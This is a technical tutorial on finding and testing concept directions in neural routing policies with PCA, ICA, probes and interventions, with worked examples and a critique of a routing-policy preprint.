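# Finding and testing concept directions in a trained policy with principal and independent components

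## What the method does and the routing policy it was tried on

In machine learning, a policy is a function that takes an observation and returns an action. A routing policy, for example, takes a map of customers and returns the next stop for a delivery van. Most policies today are neural networks, which are made of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, and the next layer takes that list as its input. The list that a chosen layer produces for a given input is called a hidden vector, written h. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers in h should stand for. Training adjusts the network's weights until the actions are good, but it doesn't label the numbers.

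Researchers have to identify the concepts a policy responds to after it has been trained. One way is to use principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA), two standard techniques for finding a small set of directions in a large body of data. The analyst compares these directions with labelled concepts, such as "this customer has a delivery deadline", then moves the hidden vector along a direction to see whether the policy's behaviour changes as expected for that concept. The network's weights stay frozen throughout.

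### Directions, projections and probes

A hidden vector h with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A direction is a vector u of length one in that space. The projection of h onto u is the dot product u·h, which measures how far h lies along u. For example, if h = (2, 1, 2) and u = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8.

Adding half of u to h gives (2.3, 1, 2.4), whose projection onto u is 3.3, 0.5 more than before. Subtracting 2.8 times u from h gives (0.32, 1, −0.24), whose projection is zero. The subtraction removes h's component along u and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged. Most of the experiments below use one of these two operations.

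A linear probe is a small model that predicts a concept from a projection. The analyst collects the hidden vector h for many inputs, labels each input, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent. With w = u and b = −2, the probe returns 0.8 for the example vector, so it predicts that the concept is present. If the predictions are accurate on new inputs, the concept is decodable from h. The same method can be used to predict quantities.

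In *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to three routing policies that solve the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest closed tour through a set of points. In LEHD, the best of the three, a probe on the last layer accounted for 94% of the variation in the distance between two points, compared with essentially none for a probe on the first hidden vectors. Another probe on the last layer could often distinguish the next stop on the optimal tour from a stop that was merely close by, scoring 0.86 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

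### Why decoding a concept is not enough

Suppose the next layer of the three-number network computes its output from only the middle number of h. Because u has a zero in the middle position, changing h along u would not change the action. A probe along u could still decode the concept correctly every time, even though the policy would not use it.

This can happen in real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, mentions leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never access. Another survey, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), treats the disconnect between the probe and the original network as a main limitation of probing. The analyst trains the probe separately, and the layers after h don't affect how well it performs.

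Testing whether the policy uses a concept requires an intervention. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) argues that if a network relies on an encoding of a concept, removing that encoding should make the network worse at a task that requires the concept. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. A linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. They then removed the directions from which a probe could predict this property, one after another, until no probe beat that baseline. Word-prediction accuracy barely changed, going from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing an equal number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. The random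 control matters because any damage to a hidden vector can hurt performance. Across the six properties they tested, which is a small sample, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance to the task.

The same gap appears in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026), which studied a small recurrent network that works on Sudokus and mazes by revising an internal draft. Probes on the network's final hidden state detected broken row, column and box rules with about 88% accuracy. Deleting the probe directions, by the subtraction shown above, had about as much effect as deleting random ones. Zeroing the network's high-level state at every step reduced its accuracy on Sudoku cells by 19.3%, so the state as a whole did matter.

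One weakness of this null result is that Rodrigues and Kang deleted only the direction that a probe had found, and a network may hold the same information along other directions. Zhang and colleagues give a clear example in LEHD, whose hidden vectors have 128 numbers. The intact network produced tours 0.57% longer than the optimum. Zeroing number 31 raised this to 0.90% and zeroing number 97 raised it to 1.80%, but zeroing both raised it to 60.43%. Testing each number separately would have missed how much the policy depends on the pair.

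In this case the probe did point to the right place, since its two largest coefficients were for 31 and 97. But the third largest, for number 126, was about four fifths the size of the one for 97, and zeroing 126 left the gap at 0.60%. A large coefficient can suggest where to intervene, but the intervention is still needed to test the effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a language model that answers True or False. They split its hidden vectors into learned features and deleted some. Deleting features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6% of the answers, compared with 1% for random features and 13 to 27% for features that the probe weighted heavily and the model's answer was also sensitive to.

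A network can also use a concept that a probe recovers poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts objects. In its middle layers, a probe recovered the count poorly from the vectors for individual objects, yet swapping one of those vectors for its counterpart from another image changed the network's answer. In the final layers, probes on such vectors were over 90% accurate, but swapping the vectors had no effect. Probe accuracy alone therefore does not show whether a network uses a concept.

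### Why look for axes before bringing in labels

An analyst could fit a probe for each concept and intervene along the probe's direction, but fitting returns a direction for any label. Elazar and colleagues point out that, in earlier work by Hewitt and Liang, probes beat chance under some conditions even on linguistically meaningless labels. The direction also depends on the label the analyst chose, so it is weak evidence of how the network's own activity is organised.

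PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the hidden vectors vary the most, and ICA finds directions whose projections are as statistically independent of one another as possible. Both methods use only the hidden vectors, without any labels. If one of the directions closely follows a concept, that is a finding about the network, because the direction was not fitted to the concept.

Another practical reason is that the list of candidates may be short. *Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering* (2026) reports on a robot policy that learned a manipulation task by imitation. Its hidden states have 512 numbers, but 29 principal components account for 90% of their variance, few enough for an analyst to examine one at a time. In the same paper, however, PCA on separate regions of the hidden space gave sets of directions that differed by 44.7 degrees on average, so a single set of axes for the whole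 space is an approximation. High variance also doesn't guarantee that a policy uses a direction, just as decodability doesn't. In LEHD, number 98 takes large values, but zeroing it changed the gap only from 0.57% to 0.59%.

### The procedure

The full analysis has five steps:

1. Record. The analyst runs the frozen policy on many inputs and stores the hidden vector for each.
2. Decompose. PCA or ICA turns the stored vectors into a set of axes, and every hidden vector gets a score on each axis.
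3. Match. The analyst correlates the scores with a concept bank, a set of labelled properties of the inputs.
4. Measure spread. For each concept, the analyst compares the best single axis with the best linear combination of several. A large difference means that no one axis carries the concept alone.
5. Intervene. The analyst changes h along a chosen direction, lets the rest of the network run, and checks whether the concept moved as predicted and whether random directions do the same.

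The first three steps alone are a common kind of study. For example, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) applied PCA to the activity of a recurrent policy and looked for two components that behave like paired regions in a fly's brain, where the difference between the two tracks turning speed and their sum tracks forward speed. The search selected components 2 and 8 from the 45 possible pairs of ten components, but it also selected a pair, 5 and 10, in a network with random weights. A search for the best match always returns something, so the match needs a reference for comparison, which is why the method has a fifth step.

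### The routing policies

The main case is Afifi's July 2026 preprint, which applies all five steps to policies for the multi-attribute vehicle routing problem. In the basic version, vehicles leave a depot, serve each customer exactly once and return, and the goal is to minimize total travel cost. Exhaustive search is infeasible for large instances. The attributes are extra rules, and *RouteFinder* (2024), a general routing network, defines the usual ones. Each vehicle has a limited capacity. Customers may have time windows in which service must begin. Some customers may be backhauls, which send goods back to the depot and are served after the deliveries on a route. Routes may be open, meaning vehicles need not return, and may have a maximum duration. *CaDA* (2024) and *MVMoE* (2024), two other learned solvers, always keep the capacity rule and switch the other four on or off, which makes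 2⁴ = 16 versions of the problem.

Routing is a convenient place to try the method because labels can be read directly from the problem's description, such as whether an instance has time windows or how much a customer has ordered. Language researchers have to annotate text to get labels of similar quality.

Policies of this type have two parts. An encoder f takes the problem instance x and produces hidden vectors, h = f(x). A decoder g then builds the routes one stop at a time. At step t, it uses h and the stops so far to give each possible next stop a probability, g(aₜ | a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, h). Afifi searches the encoder's hidden vectors for concept directions, looking for constraints at the level of the whole instance, the single customer, and the link between two customers.

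Afifi compares three encoders. ATT is an attention encoder, which updates each customer's vector with a weighted mixture of all the other customers' vectors. UNIMP is a graph encoder, which passes information between customers along the edges of a graph. UNIMPMOE is UNIMP with a mixture-of-experts layer, which contains several small networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each expert contributes for each input. Two inputs can therefore be processed quite differently by the same layer, which is one reason to suspect that a concept might not lie along a single axis there. Afifi's results also suggest this.

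There are two decoders. HARD-MASK forbids infeasible moves. *MVMoE* describes a mask of this kind, which at every step excludes each customer whose demand exceeds the vehicle's remaining capacity or whose time window will have closed by the time the vehicle arrives. For example, if the time is 3 and the drive takes 2, a customer whose window closes at 4 is excluded. RECOURSE excludes only the customers already served, so the policy may choose an infeasible move, but it is penalized when it does.

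This difference is relevant to whether the policy uses the information that a probe can decode from it. Under HARD-MASK, a fixed rule outside the network enforces feasibility. The encoder could carry information about time windows only because they are in its input, and the rest of the policy is under little pressure to use it. A RECOURSE policy that ignores time windows is penalized during training, so one would expect the constraints to affect its choices more, although a probe might do equally well on both policies.

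Three encoders and two decoders give six variants. Afifi trained each variant on problems with 50 customers, using four random seeds, and analysed them on 128 instances. Over the set of problems, the HARD-MASK variants produce solutions that cost on average 1.39 to 1.82% more than the best known ones, and the RECOURSE variants 2.78 to 2.91% more. Letting a policy break the rules evidently makes its solutions somewhat worse, but all six variants are competitive solvers, so the analysis examines the hidden vectors of policies that work. The preprint also contains a separate study of the decoders, which traces individual routing choices back to features of the input.

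Some caution is warranted because the source is a single-author preprint, whereas Zhang and colleagues published their probing study in the main conference track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Afifi also acknowledges that the encoder analysis depends on a supervised concept dictionary and so tests only for structure that someone thought to name. PCA and ICA find axes without labels, but the names for those axes can only come from the concept bank. If a policy organises its routes around a property missing from the bank, the axis for that property will look meaningless.

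## Recording hidden vectors and finding principal components

The analysis starts from a table with one row for each recorded hidden vector. PCA depends only on the variance of each column and the covariance between columns, which measures how much two columns rise and fall together. Any decision that changes these values also changes the principal axes, including decisions the analyst makes before running the policy.

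### PCA step by step

Suppose a policy's hidden vectors have two numbers and respond to two concepts, s₁ and s₂. Each concept equals +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, independently of the other, and

h = s₁(2, 1) + s₂(1, 2).

Only four hidden vectors are possible: (3, 3) when both concepts are +1, (1, −1) when only s₁ is, (−1, 1) when only s₂ is, and (−3, −3) when neither is.

To run PCA, the analyst first subtracts the mean hidden vector, h̄, from every row. Here h̄ is (0, 0), so nothing changes. The next step is to compute the covariance matrix,

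C = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ,

where n is the number of rows. The first number in h is 2s₁ + s₂, so its variance is 4 + 1 = 5. The second is s₁ + 2s₂, which also has variance 5. Their covariance is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. C therefore has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5).

Along a direction u of length one, the projections have variance uᵀCu. To find the direction with the most variance, the analyst maximizes uᵀCu while holding uᵀu at 1. Setting the derivative of uᵀCu − λ(uᵀu − 1) to zero gives

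Cu = λu.

A vector u that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of C, and λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ gives uᵀCu = λ, so the eigenvalue is the variance along u. The first principal component, PC1, is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. PC2 has the most variance of all directions perpendicular to PC1, so it is the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue. Later components follow the same pattern.

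In the example, C(1, 1) = (9, 9) and C(1, −1) = (1, −1), so the eigenvalues are 9 and 1. Scaled to length one, PC1 is (1, 1)/√2 and PC2 is (1, −1)/√2. PC1 explains 9/(9 + 1) = 90% of the variance.

The score of h on axis k is zₖ = uₖ·(h − h̄). Here z₁ = 3(s₁ + s₂)/√2 and z₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2, so PC1 tracks the sum of the two concepts and PC2 tracks their difference. Neither axis matches a single concept, and no pair of principal axes could match both, because principal axes are perpendicular and the concept directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) are only 37 degrees apart.

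The scores are uncorrelated (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*) because the covariance of z₁ and z₂ is u₁ᵀCu₂ = λ₂u₁ᵀu₂, which is zero for perpendicular axes. They can still be dependent. In the example, z₂ is zero whenever z₁ is not, so one score carries information about the other. ICA uses this remaining dependence to recover the concepts.

The same problem arises in climate science, where PCA is called empirical orthogonal function analysis. In *Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, Monahan, Fyfe and colleagues (2009) analyze a model of a jet of wind whose strength and position vary independently. When the changes in position are relatively large, the score on the leading axis is proportional to the jet's strength multiplied by its displacement, so it does not measure either one separately.

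The sign of an axis is also arbitrary. If u satisfies Cu = λu, so does −u, and software may return either. A negative score on PC1 therefore can't be interpreted until the analyst knows which way PC1 points. An analyst who averages scores or correlations across separately trained policies has to align the signs first, or real effects can cancel out.

### Choosing a layer and a level

A concept can only have an axis in a layer where the hidden vectors vary with it. In LEHD, for example, the first hidden vectors would have been a poor place to look for distance. Researchers often record late layers because they are closer to the network's choice of action. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) studied a robot arm that learned to pick up objects. They recorded the 64 numbers from the last layer before the network splits into one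 part that chooses actions and another that estimates future reward.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) uses the encoder's output vectors. Because the encoder runs before the decoder, these vectors can't track anything that changes along a route, such as how full the vehicle is.

The encoder gives each customer a separate vector, so studying whole instances or pairs of customers takes an extra step. To get one vector for an instance, the analyst has to pool the customers' vectors, for example by averaging them. This can remove an axis entirely. Suppose the first number in h is +1 in instances with time windows and −1 in the others, while the second number is +3 for one customer and −3 for another. Two instances with two customers each then give

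(1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3), (−1, −3).

The second number has variance 9 and the first has variance 1, so PC1 lies along the second. Averaging within each instance leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where only the first number varies, so PC1 lies along the first. In general, the covariance of the customer vectors equals the covariance of the instance averages plus the average covariance within instances, and averaging discards the within-instance part.

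Representing a pair by subtracting one customer's vector from the other's can also lose information. Both instances above give (0, 6), which leaves out the time windows. Joining the two vectors end to end would keep that information. Adding customer vectors instead of averaging them makes the result grow with the number of customers, so in a sample with instances of different sizes, PC1 might mostly measure size. Afifi avoids that problem by using 50 customers throughout, but doesn't state how the study pooled the customers or built the pairs, which makes the axes harder to reproduce.

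The level also affects how much evidence there is. With 128 instances, the analyst has 128 instance vectors, 6,400 customer vectors and 313,600 ordered pairs. For a property of the whole instance, such as whether routes are open, the larger tables still contain only 128 independent cases.

### Choosing inputs and rollouts

PCA describes how h varies over the sampled inputs, so a different sample can give different axes for the same network. If every sampled instance has time windows, their presence adds nothing to the covariance, and no axis will show it. Afifi draws instances in which any subset of the constraints may be active, which reduces this risk.

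Less extreme imbalances also shift the principal components. Suppose s₂ is +1 on 95% of inputs in the worked example. Its variance falls from 1 to 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19, and the rows of C become (4.19, 2.38) and (2.38, 1.76). PC1 turns from 45 degrees to about 31 degrees, which is about 5 degrees from s₁'s direction, (2, 1). An analyst would then find an axis that follows s₁ closely, mainly because s₂ hardly varied.

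McInroe and colleagues recorded h at every step of three episodes in which the robot succeeded. They chose successful episodes to cover a wide range of rewards, but this leaves out situations that occur only when the robot fails. They also tested policies with random weights. One took its input from a separate network that had already learned to compress the camera images, and PCA on its hidden vectors grouped situations by reward about as well as it did for a trained policy. An untrained policy that took raw images showed no such grouping. The grouping in a PCA plot can therefore come from the inputs rather than from anything the policy has learned.

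Recording every step creates another difficulty, because one step's hidden vector usually resembles the next. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk, in which each vector is the previous one plus a random step. They were interested in how a network's weights move during training, but the mathematics applies to any such sequence. When the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, component k explains a share of the variance close to

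6/(π²k²),

which is 61% for PC1, 15% for PC2 and 7% for PC3. This happens even when the steps favour no direction. The scores are smooth as well: on PC1 they trace half a cosine wave from the start of the walk to the end, and on PC2 a full wave.

An analyst could mistake such an axis for a concept. Half a cosine wave has a correlation of about 0.99, ignoring sign, with elapsed time, so anything that rises steadily during a rollout, such as the number of customers served, would match PC1 almost perfectly. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns that turning points in these plots can also be artefacts. That paper uses PCA to track networks during training, and it accepts a trend in the plots only because a separate measure of performance shows the same trend.

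Real rollouts aren't pure random walks. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also consider walks with a pull back towards the origin, and at one setting of the pull the steps become fully independent and the artefact disappears. Most rollouts probably fall somewhere in between. One way to judge how bad the problem is comes from Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005), in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, who estimate the number of independent samples in a weather record as

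n* = n(1 − r²)/(1 + r²),

where r is the correlation between one time step and the next. Three robot episodes of 40 actions give 120 vectors. If r were 0.9, these would be worth about 13 independent ones.

The simplest remedy is to take one step from each of many separate rollouts. Subsampling can also reveal structure that the artefact hides. *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017) compared a walk that moved equally in 100 dimensions with one that moved ten times as far in 14 of them. Ordinary PCA put most of the variance on a single axis in both cases, while a version that tests the axes on held-out data identified the 14 dimensions.

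The statistician Ian Jolliffe, quoted in *Acoustic-Emergent Phonology in the Amplitude Envelope of Child-Directed Speech*, holds that dependence between samples does little harm when PCA is used descriptively. That is a fair defence of a plot of three particular episodes, but a weaker one for claiming that an axis carries a concept on inputs outside the sample. Afifi's encoder analysis doesn't face this problem at the instance level, because the encoder runs only once per instance.

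### Centring and scaling

If the analyst doesn't subtract the mean, PC1 tends to point at the mean. Suppose every hidden vector in the worked example also contains a constant (10, 0). Without centring, the matrix has rows (105, 4) and (4, 5), and PC1 lies about 2 degrees from (1, 0). PC1 then accounts for almost all of the total but has little to do with either concept.

Scaling is more a matter of judgement. Multiplying the first number in h by 10 and dividing the next layer's weight on it by 10 would leave the policy's behaviour unchanged, but the covariance matrix would have rows (500, 40) and (40, 5), and PC1 would turn from 45 degrees to about 5. Dividing each number by its standard deviation before running PCA undoes this change and puts PC1 back at 45 degrees. But a number that barely varies, perhaps only because of noise, then counts as much as any other. Neither choice is right for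 every network, so a careful analyst would report which one they made and check whether the other gives similar main axes. Afifi reports neither centring nor scaling.

### A direction of small variance can decide the action

Suppose the layer after h subtracts the second number in h from the first, and the policy turns right if the result is positive, turns left if it is negative, and goes straight if it is zero. In the worked example, the result is s₁ − s₂, which is √2 times the score on PC2. The action then depends only on PC2, which explains 10% of the variance. Deleting PC1 would not change any action, while deleting PC2 would make the policy go straight every time. If the part of h along PC1 were ten times as large, PC2 would explain about 0.1% of the variance and would still determine every action.

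*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a small network learned to report two features of its input. The easy feature was a linear function of the input, and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network reported both correctly on every new input. In the layer just before the output, however, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. The top principal components clearly separated the inputs by the easy feature but showed no clear sign of the hard one.

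Part of the gap arises because networks tend to learn easy features first, and it narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first. A nonlinear feature can also be computed in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. The original study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), notes that PCA favours high-variance features by design, and suggests that this bias may help explain why simplified versions of a network, built from its top components, can fail on unfamiliar inputs.

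An analyst who keeps only enough components to explain 90% of the variance may discard something the policy needs. In the robot policy from *Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering*, this cutoff would drop 483 of the 512 dimensions.

### When the axes are unstable

The analyst computes C from a finite sample, so its eigenvalues contain error. North, Bell, Cahalan and Moeng published the standard estimate in 1982, in a paper on climate data. As Quadrelli and colleagues restate it, the sampling error of an eigenvalue λ from n independent samples is roughly

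λ√(2/n).

With 128 samples, the error in an eigenvalue λ is λ/8, or 12.5%. If two eigenvalues are within about 12% of each other, the gap between them is smaller than the error in either, and the two axes can mix freely. Another sample of 128 inputs might then give quite different axes in the same plane.

To see why, suppose s₁ and s₂ in the worked example take opposite values on 90% of inputs. Their correlation is then −0.8, and C has the rows (1.8, 0) and (0, 1.8), so every direction has the same variance. PCA still returns two perpendicular axes, but which two depends on chance. Only the mix of inputs has changed, not the network or its concepts.

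Quadrelli and colleagues also estimate how far an axis strays. If q is the smaller eigenvalue divided by the larger, mixing between the two axes typically turns each by an angle of √q/((1 − q)√n), in radians. For 128 samples, this gives:

| Smaller eigenvalue ÷ larger | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 0.11 (the worked example) | 2° |
| 0.50 | 7° |
| 0.70 | 14° |
| 0.80 | 23° |

The formula breaks down as the ratio approaches 1. Quadrelli and colleagues test whether the two eigenvalues are separated by checking whether their error ranges overlap. At 128 samples, the smaller eigenvalue must be below about 78% of the larger to pass, so a gap of just over 12% fails. Later axes are usually less certain than PC1 because they can mix with neighbours on both sides.

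Gille, in *Details and Variations on Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, recommends treating axes with close eigenvalues as a coupled pair. The plane they span can be stable even when the individual axes are not, so the analyst can still ask whether a concept lies in that plane. An easy way to check for instability directly is to redraw the 128 instances with replacement many times and measure how far each axis turns. Afifi reports that the leading axes were stable across random seeds but gives no figure and doesn't publish the eigenvalues.

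### Effective rank

The eigenvalues also indicate how many directions the hidden vectors occupy. Counting the nonzero ones is not very informative, since noise makes almost all of them nonzero. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a measure that takes their sizes into account. It uses the singular values of a matrix, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which for a covariance matrix are the same as its eigenvalues. Dividing each by their sum gives shares pₖ, and the effective rank is

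exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ).

The result is 1 if a single direction has everything and m if m directions have equal shares.

For the covariance matrix in the worked example, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so the effective rank is exp(0.325) = 1.38. An analyst could also apply the formula to the centred table of hidden vectors. The singular values of that table are in the ratio 3 to 1, because they are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. The shares are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the effective rank is 1.75, which is more than a quarter higher for the same data.

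Afifi's values for the routing policies are:

| Encoder | HARD-MASK | RECOURSE |
|---|---|---|
| ATT | 14.4 | 14.2 |
| UNIMP | 15.7 | 15.3 |
| UNIMPMOE | 15.95 | 15.5 |

All four graph-encoder variants have a higher effective rank than both ATT variants, which suggests that the graph encoders spread their variation slightly more evenly. None of the encoders has collapsed onto a few directions. Afifi also concludes that the graph encoders use a wider portion of their representation space, but the evidence for this is weak. The smallest gap between a graph encoder and ATT is 0.9, about 6%, while changing only the decoder shifts effective rank by up to 0.45, and the table gives no error ranges. Small samples also tend to inflate the largest eigenvalues and shrink the smallest, which biases effective rank downwards, though probably by a similar amount for all six variants.

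An effective rank of 15 does not mean that a policy has 15 concepts. The value is the same whether 15 directions have equal shares of the total or one direction has half and 56 others split the rest evenly. The effective rank also does not show which directions the decoder uses.

Afifi doesn't say which matrix the singular values come from, and this affects how far to trust the individual axes. If the values fall by a constant ratio, an effective rank of 15 requires each to be about 83% of the one before. If they come from the covariance matrix, neighbouring eigenvalues have the same ratio, and with 128 instances they fail the overlap test. If they come from the table of hidden vectors, the eigenvalue ratio is the square of that, about 70%, and neighbouring axes are distinct enough to examine one at a time.

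## Finding independent components

In the worked example, PCA returned one axis for the sum of the two concepts and another for their difference. ICA recovers the two concepts themselves from the same hidden vectors. It can do this because it makes a stronger assumption about how a network combines concepts, but real policies may violate that assumption in several ways.

### The ICA model

ICA assumes that, after centring,

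h = As.

Here s is a list of statistically independent quantities, called sources, and A is a fixed mixing matrix. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces the model with the example of two people speaking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices, and ICA recovers the voices from the recordings even though the weights are unknown. In a policy, the sources would be concepts and the recordings would be the numbers in h. In the worked example, s is (s₁, s₂) and the columns of A are (2, 1) and (1, 2).

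Two sources are independent if the value of one gives no information about the value of the other. This is stricter than the zero correlation between PCA scores.

Even with perfect data, ICA can't determine the scale, sign or order of the sources. Doubling s₁ and halving the first column of A gives the same h, so ICA sets the variance of every source to one by convention. The signs are arbitrary, as they are in PCA. The order is also arbitrary, because swapping the two sources along with their columns leaves h unchanged. A component's number therefore doesn't indicate its importance, whereas in PCA component 1 explains more variance than component 7. An analyst who wants a ranking can compare the squared lengths of the columns of A, which measure how much variance each component adds to h. In the example both are 5, and they add up to the total variance of 10.

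### Whitening leaves only a rotation to find

Most ICA algorithms begin by whitening the data, which means dividing each PCA score by its standard deviation. The standard deviations in the worked example are 3 and 1, so the whitened vector is

v = ((s₁ + s₂)/√2, (s₁ − s₂)/√2).

Both numbers now have a variance of one, and their covariance is zero. The four hidden vectors have become (√2, 0), (0, √2), (0, −√2) and (−√2, 0), the corners of a square whose diagonals lie along the axes. The same four cases plotted against s₁ and s₂ are at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which form the same square turned by 45 degrees.

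In general, if the whitening step is v = Kh, then v = KAs. Because the sources are uncorrelated with variance one, the covariance matrix of v is KA(KA)ᵀ, which whitening makes the identity matrix. A square matrix whose product with its transpose is the identity preserves all lengths and angles, so KA must be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) describes the remaining problem as finding a single rotation matrix. This reduces the unknowns from four matrix entries to one angle for hidden vectors with two numbers, and from 16,384 entries to 8,128 angles for those with 128.

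Covariance can't determine the remaining rotation, because every rotation of v has the same covariance matrix. ICA has to use the shape of the distribution to find that rotation.

### Why non-Gaussian projections identify the concepts

The central limit theorem implies that a sum of independent quantities usually has a distribution closer to a Gaussian, or bell curve, than the quantities themselves. Every projection of v is a weighted sum of the sources, so the projections that look least Gaussian should be the individual sources.

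Hyvärinen and Oja's simplest measure of this is kurtosis. For a projection y with mean zero and variance one, it is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3,

where E means the average over inputs. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of zero. Flat distributions have negative values, and distributions with rare extreme values have positive ones. Each concept in the worked example is always +1 or −1, so its kurtosis is 1 − 3 = −2. A projection y = as₁ + bs₂ with a² + b² = 1 has

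kurt(y) = a⁴ kurt(s₁) + b⁴ kurt(s₂) = −2(a⁴ + b⁴).

Ignoring sign, this is 2 when y is one of the concepts and 1, its minimum, when a and b are equal, as they are for both principal axes. The principal axes are therefore the most Gaussian projections, and ICA selects the directions farthest from them.

If both sources are Gaussian, ICA cannot recover them, because the density of v depends only on distance from the origin and the cloud of points looks the same after any rotation. ICA can still recover a single Gaussian source, because it can find all the others and the last one must lie along the remaining perpendicular direction. *Measure Transformed Independent Component Analysis* (2013) states the general result that the data determine A, up to the order and scale of its columns, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

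ICA relies on components being non-Gaussian, and this condition could fail for a routing policy. Whether an instance has time windows is a yes-or-no property, so it is far from Gaussian. The average demand of 50 customers combines many separate demands, so it will be nearly Gaussian even if individual demands are not. If demands are independent and spread evenly over a range, one customer's demand has an excess kurtosis of −1.2 and the average over 50 customers has −0.024, compared with 0 for a Gaussian. Averaging the customer vectors may therefore make some concepts nearly Gaussian while leaving others non-Gaussian.

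For a yes-or-no concept present on a share p of inputs, the kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6, so it depends heavily on how common the concept is:

| Share of inputs with the concept | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 50% | −2 |
| 21% | 0 |
| 5% | 15 |
| 1% | 95 |

Rare concepts stand out most, while a concept present on about 21% of inputs has zero kurtosis, even though it takes only two values. The table shows that an ordinary label can come close to zero kurtosis, although Hyvärinen and Oja consider non-Gaussian variables with zero kurtosis very rare. Kurtosis is also sensitive to outliers because it raises every score to the fourth power. Analysts often replace it with the average of log cosh(y), which grows much more slowly for large scores.

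### FastICA

FastICA is a widely used algorithm for finding the rotation. It works as follows:

1. Centre and whiten the hidden vectors.
2. Choose a random vector w of length one and compute y = w·v for every input.
3. Replace w with E[v g(y)] − E[g′(y)]w. The function g depends on the measure of non-Gaussianity. For kurtosis it is y³, so the new w is E[vy³] − 3w.
4. Rescale w to length one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until w stops changing, apart from its sign.
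6. Start again for the next component, but after each update subtract from w its projections onto the vectors already found.

A parallel version updates all the vectors together and makes them perpendicular after each pass.

In the worked example, y is always as₁ + bs₂ for some a and b. Step 3 changes a to −2a³ and b to −2b³, and step 4 rescales them, so each pass cubes the ratio b/a. If the random start has a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, the ratio goes from 0.75 to 0.42, 0.075 and 0.0004. After three passes, y is s₁ to within a rounding error, apart from its sign. The second vector must be perpendicular to the first, so it gives s₂. If b had been larger than a at the start, FastICA would have found s₂ first, which is one reason the order of the components has no meaning.

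A start exactly on a principal axis has a ratio of 1. Cubing leaves the ratio at 1, so the algorithm never moves. A random start almost never falls exactly on a principal axis, and any small difference between a and b grows with each pass.

### Read directions and write directions

FastICA returns a vector w in the whitened space, but the analyst needs directions for h itself. Since y = w·Kh = (Kᵀw)·h, the component's score is the dot product of h with Kᵀw, its read direction. In the worked example, the read direction for s₁ is (2, −1)/3. Its dot product with the hidden vector (1, −1) is (2 + 1)/3 = 1, which is correct because that vector occurs when s₁ is +1 and s₂ is −1.

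The write direction for s₁ is the first column of A, (2, 1), which describes how h changes when s₁ rises by one and s₂ stays the same. It is 53 degrees from the read direction for s₁, (2, −1). A concept's reading must not change when other concepts change, so its read direction must be perpendicular to their write directions. The vector (2, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 2), the write direction for s₂. In PCA, the axes are perpendicular to one another, so a single vector can be used for both reading and writing.

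If the read directions are the rows of a square matrix R, the write directions are the columns of R⁻¹. When the components are uncorrelated and have a variance of one, the analyst can also get a write direction by multiplying the read direction by C, the covariance matrix of h. In the example, the write direction for s₁ is C(2, −1)/3 = (6, 3)/3 = (2, 1). The distinction between read and write directions matters when the analyst intervenes, because adding the read direction for s₁ to h would also change the score for s₂.

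Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, make the same distinction for image networks, calling the write direction an encoding direction and the read direction a decoding direction. They note that most earlier methods search for only one of the two, and that many use a decoding direction for tasks that call for an encoding direction. Their method clusters hidden vectors by direction, rather than using ICA, to find decoding directions. It estimates an encoding direction for each, and uses the network's weights to favour pairs that influence the network's predictions. On synthetic data with known pairs, it recovered the true pairs where earlier methods failed.

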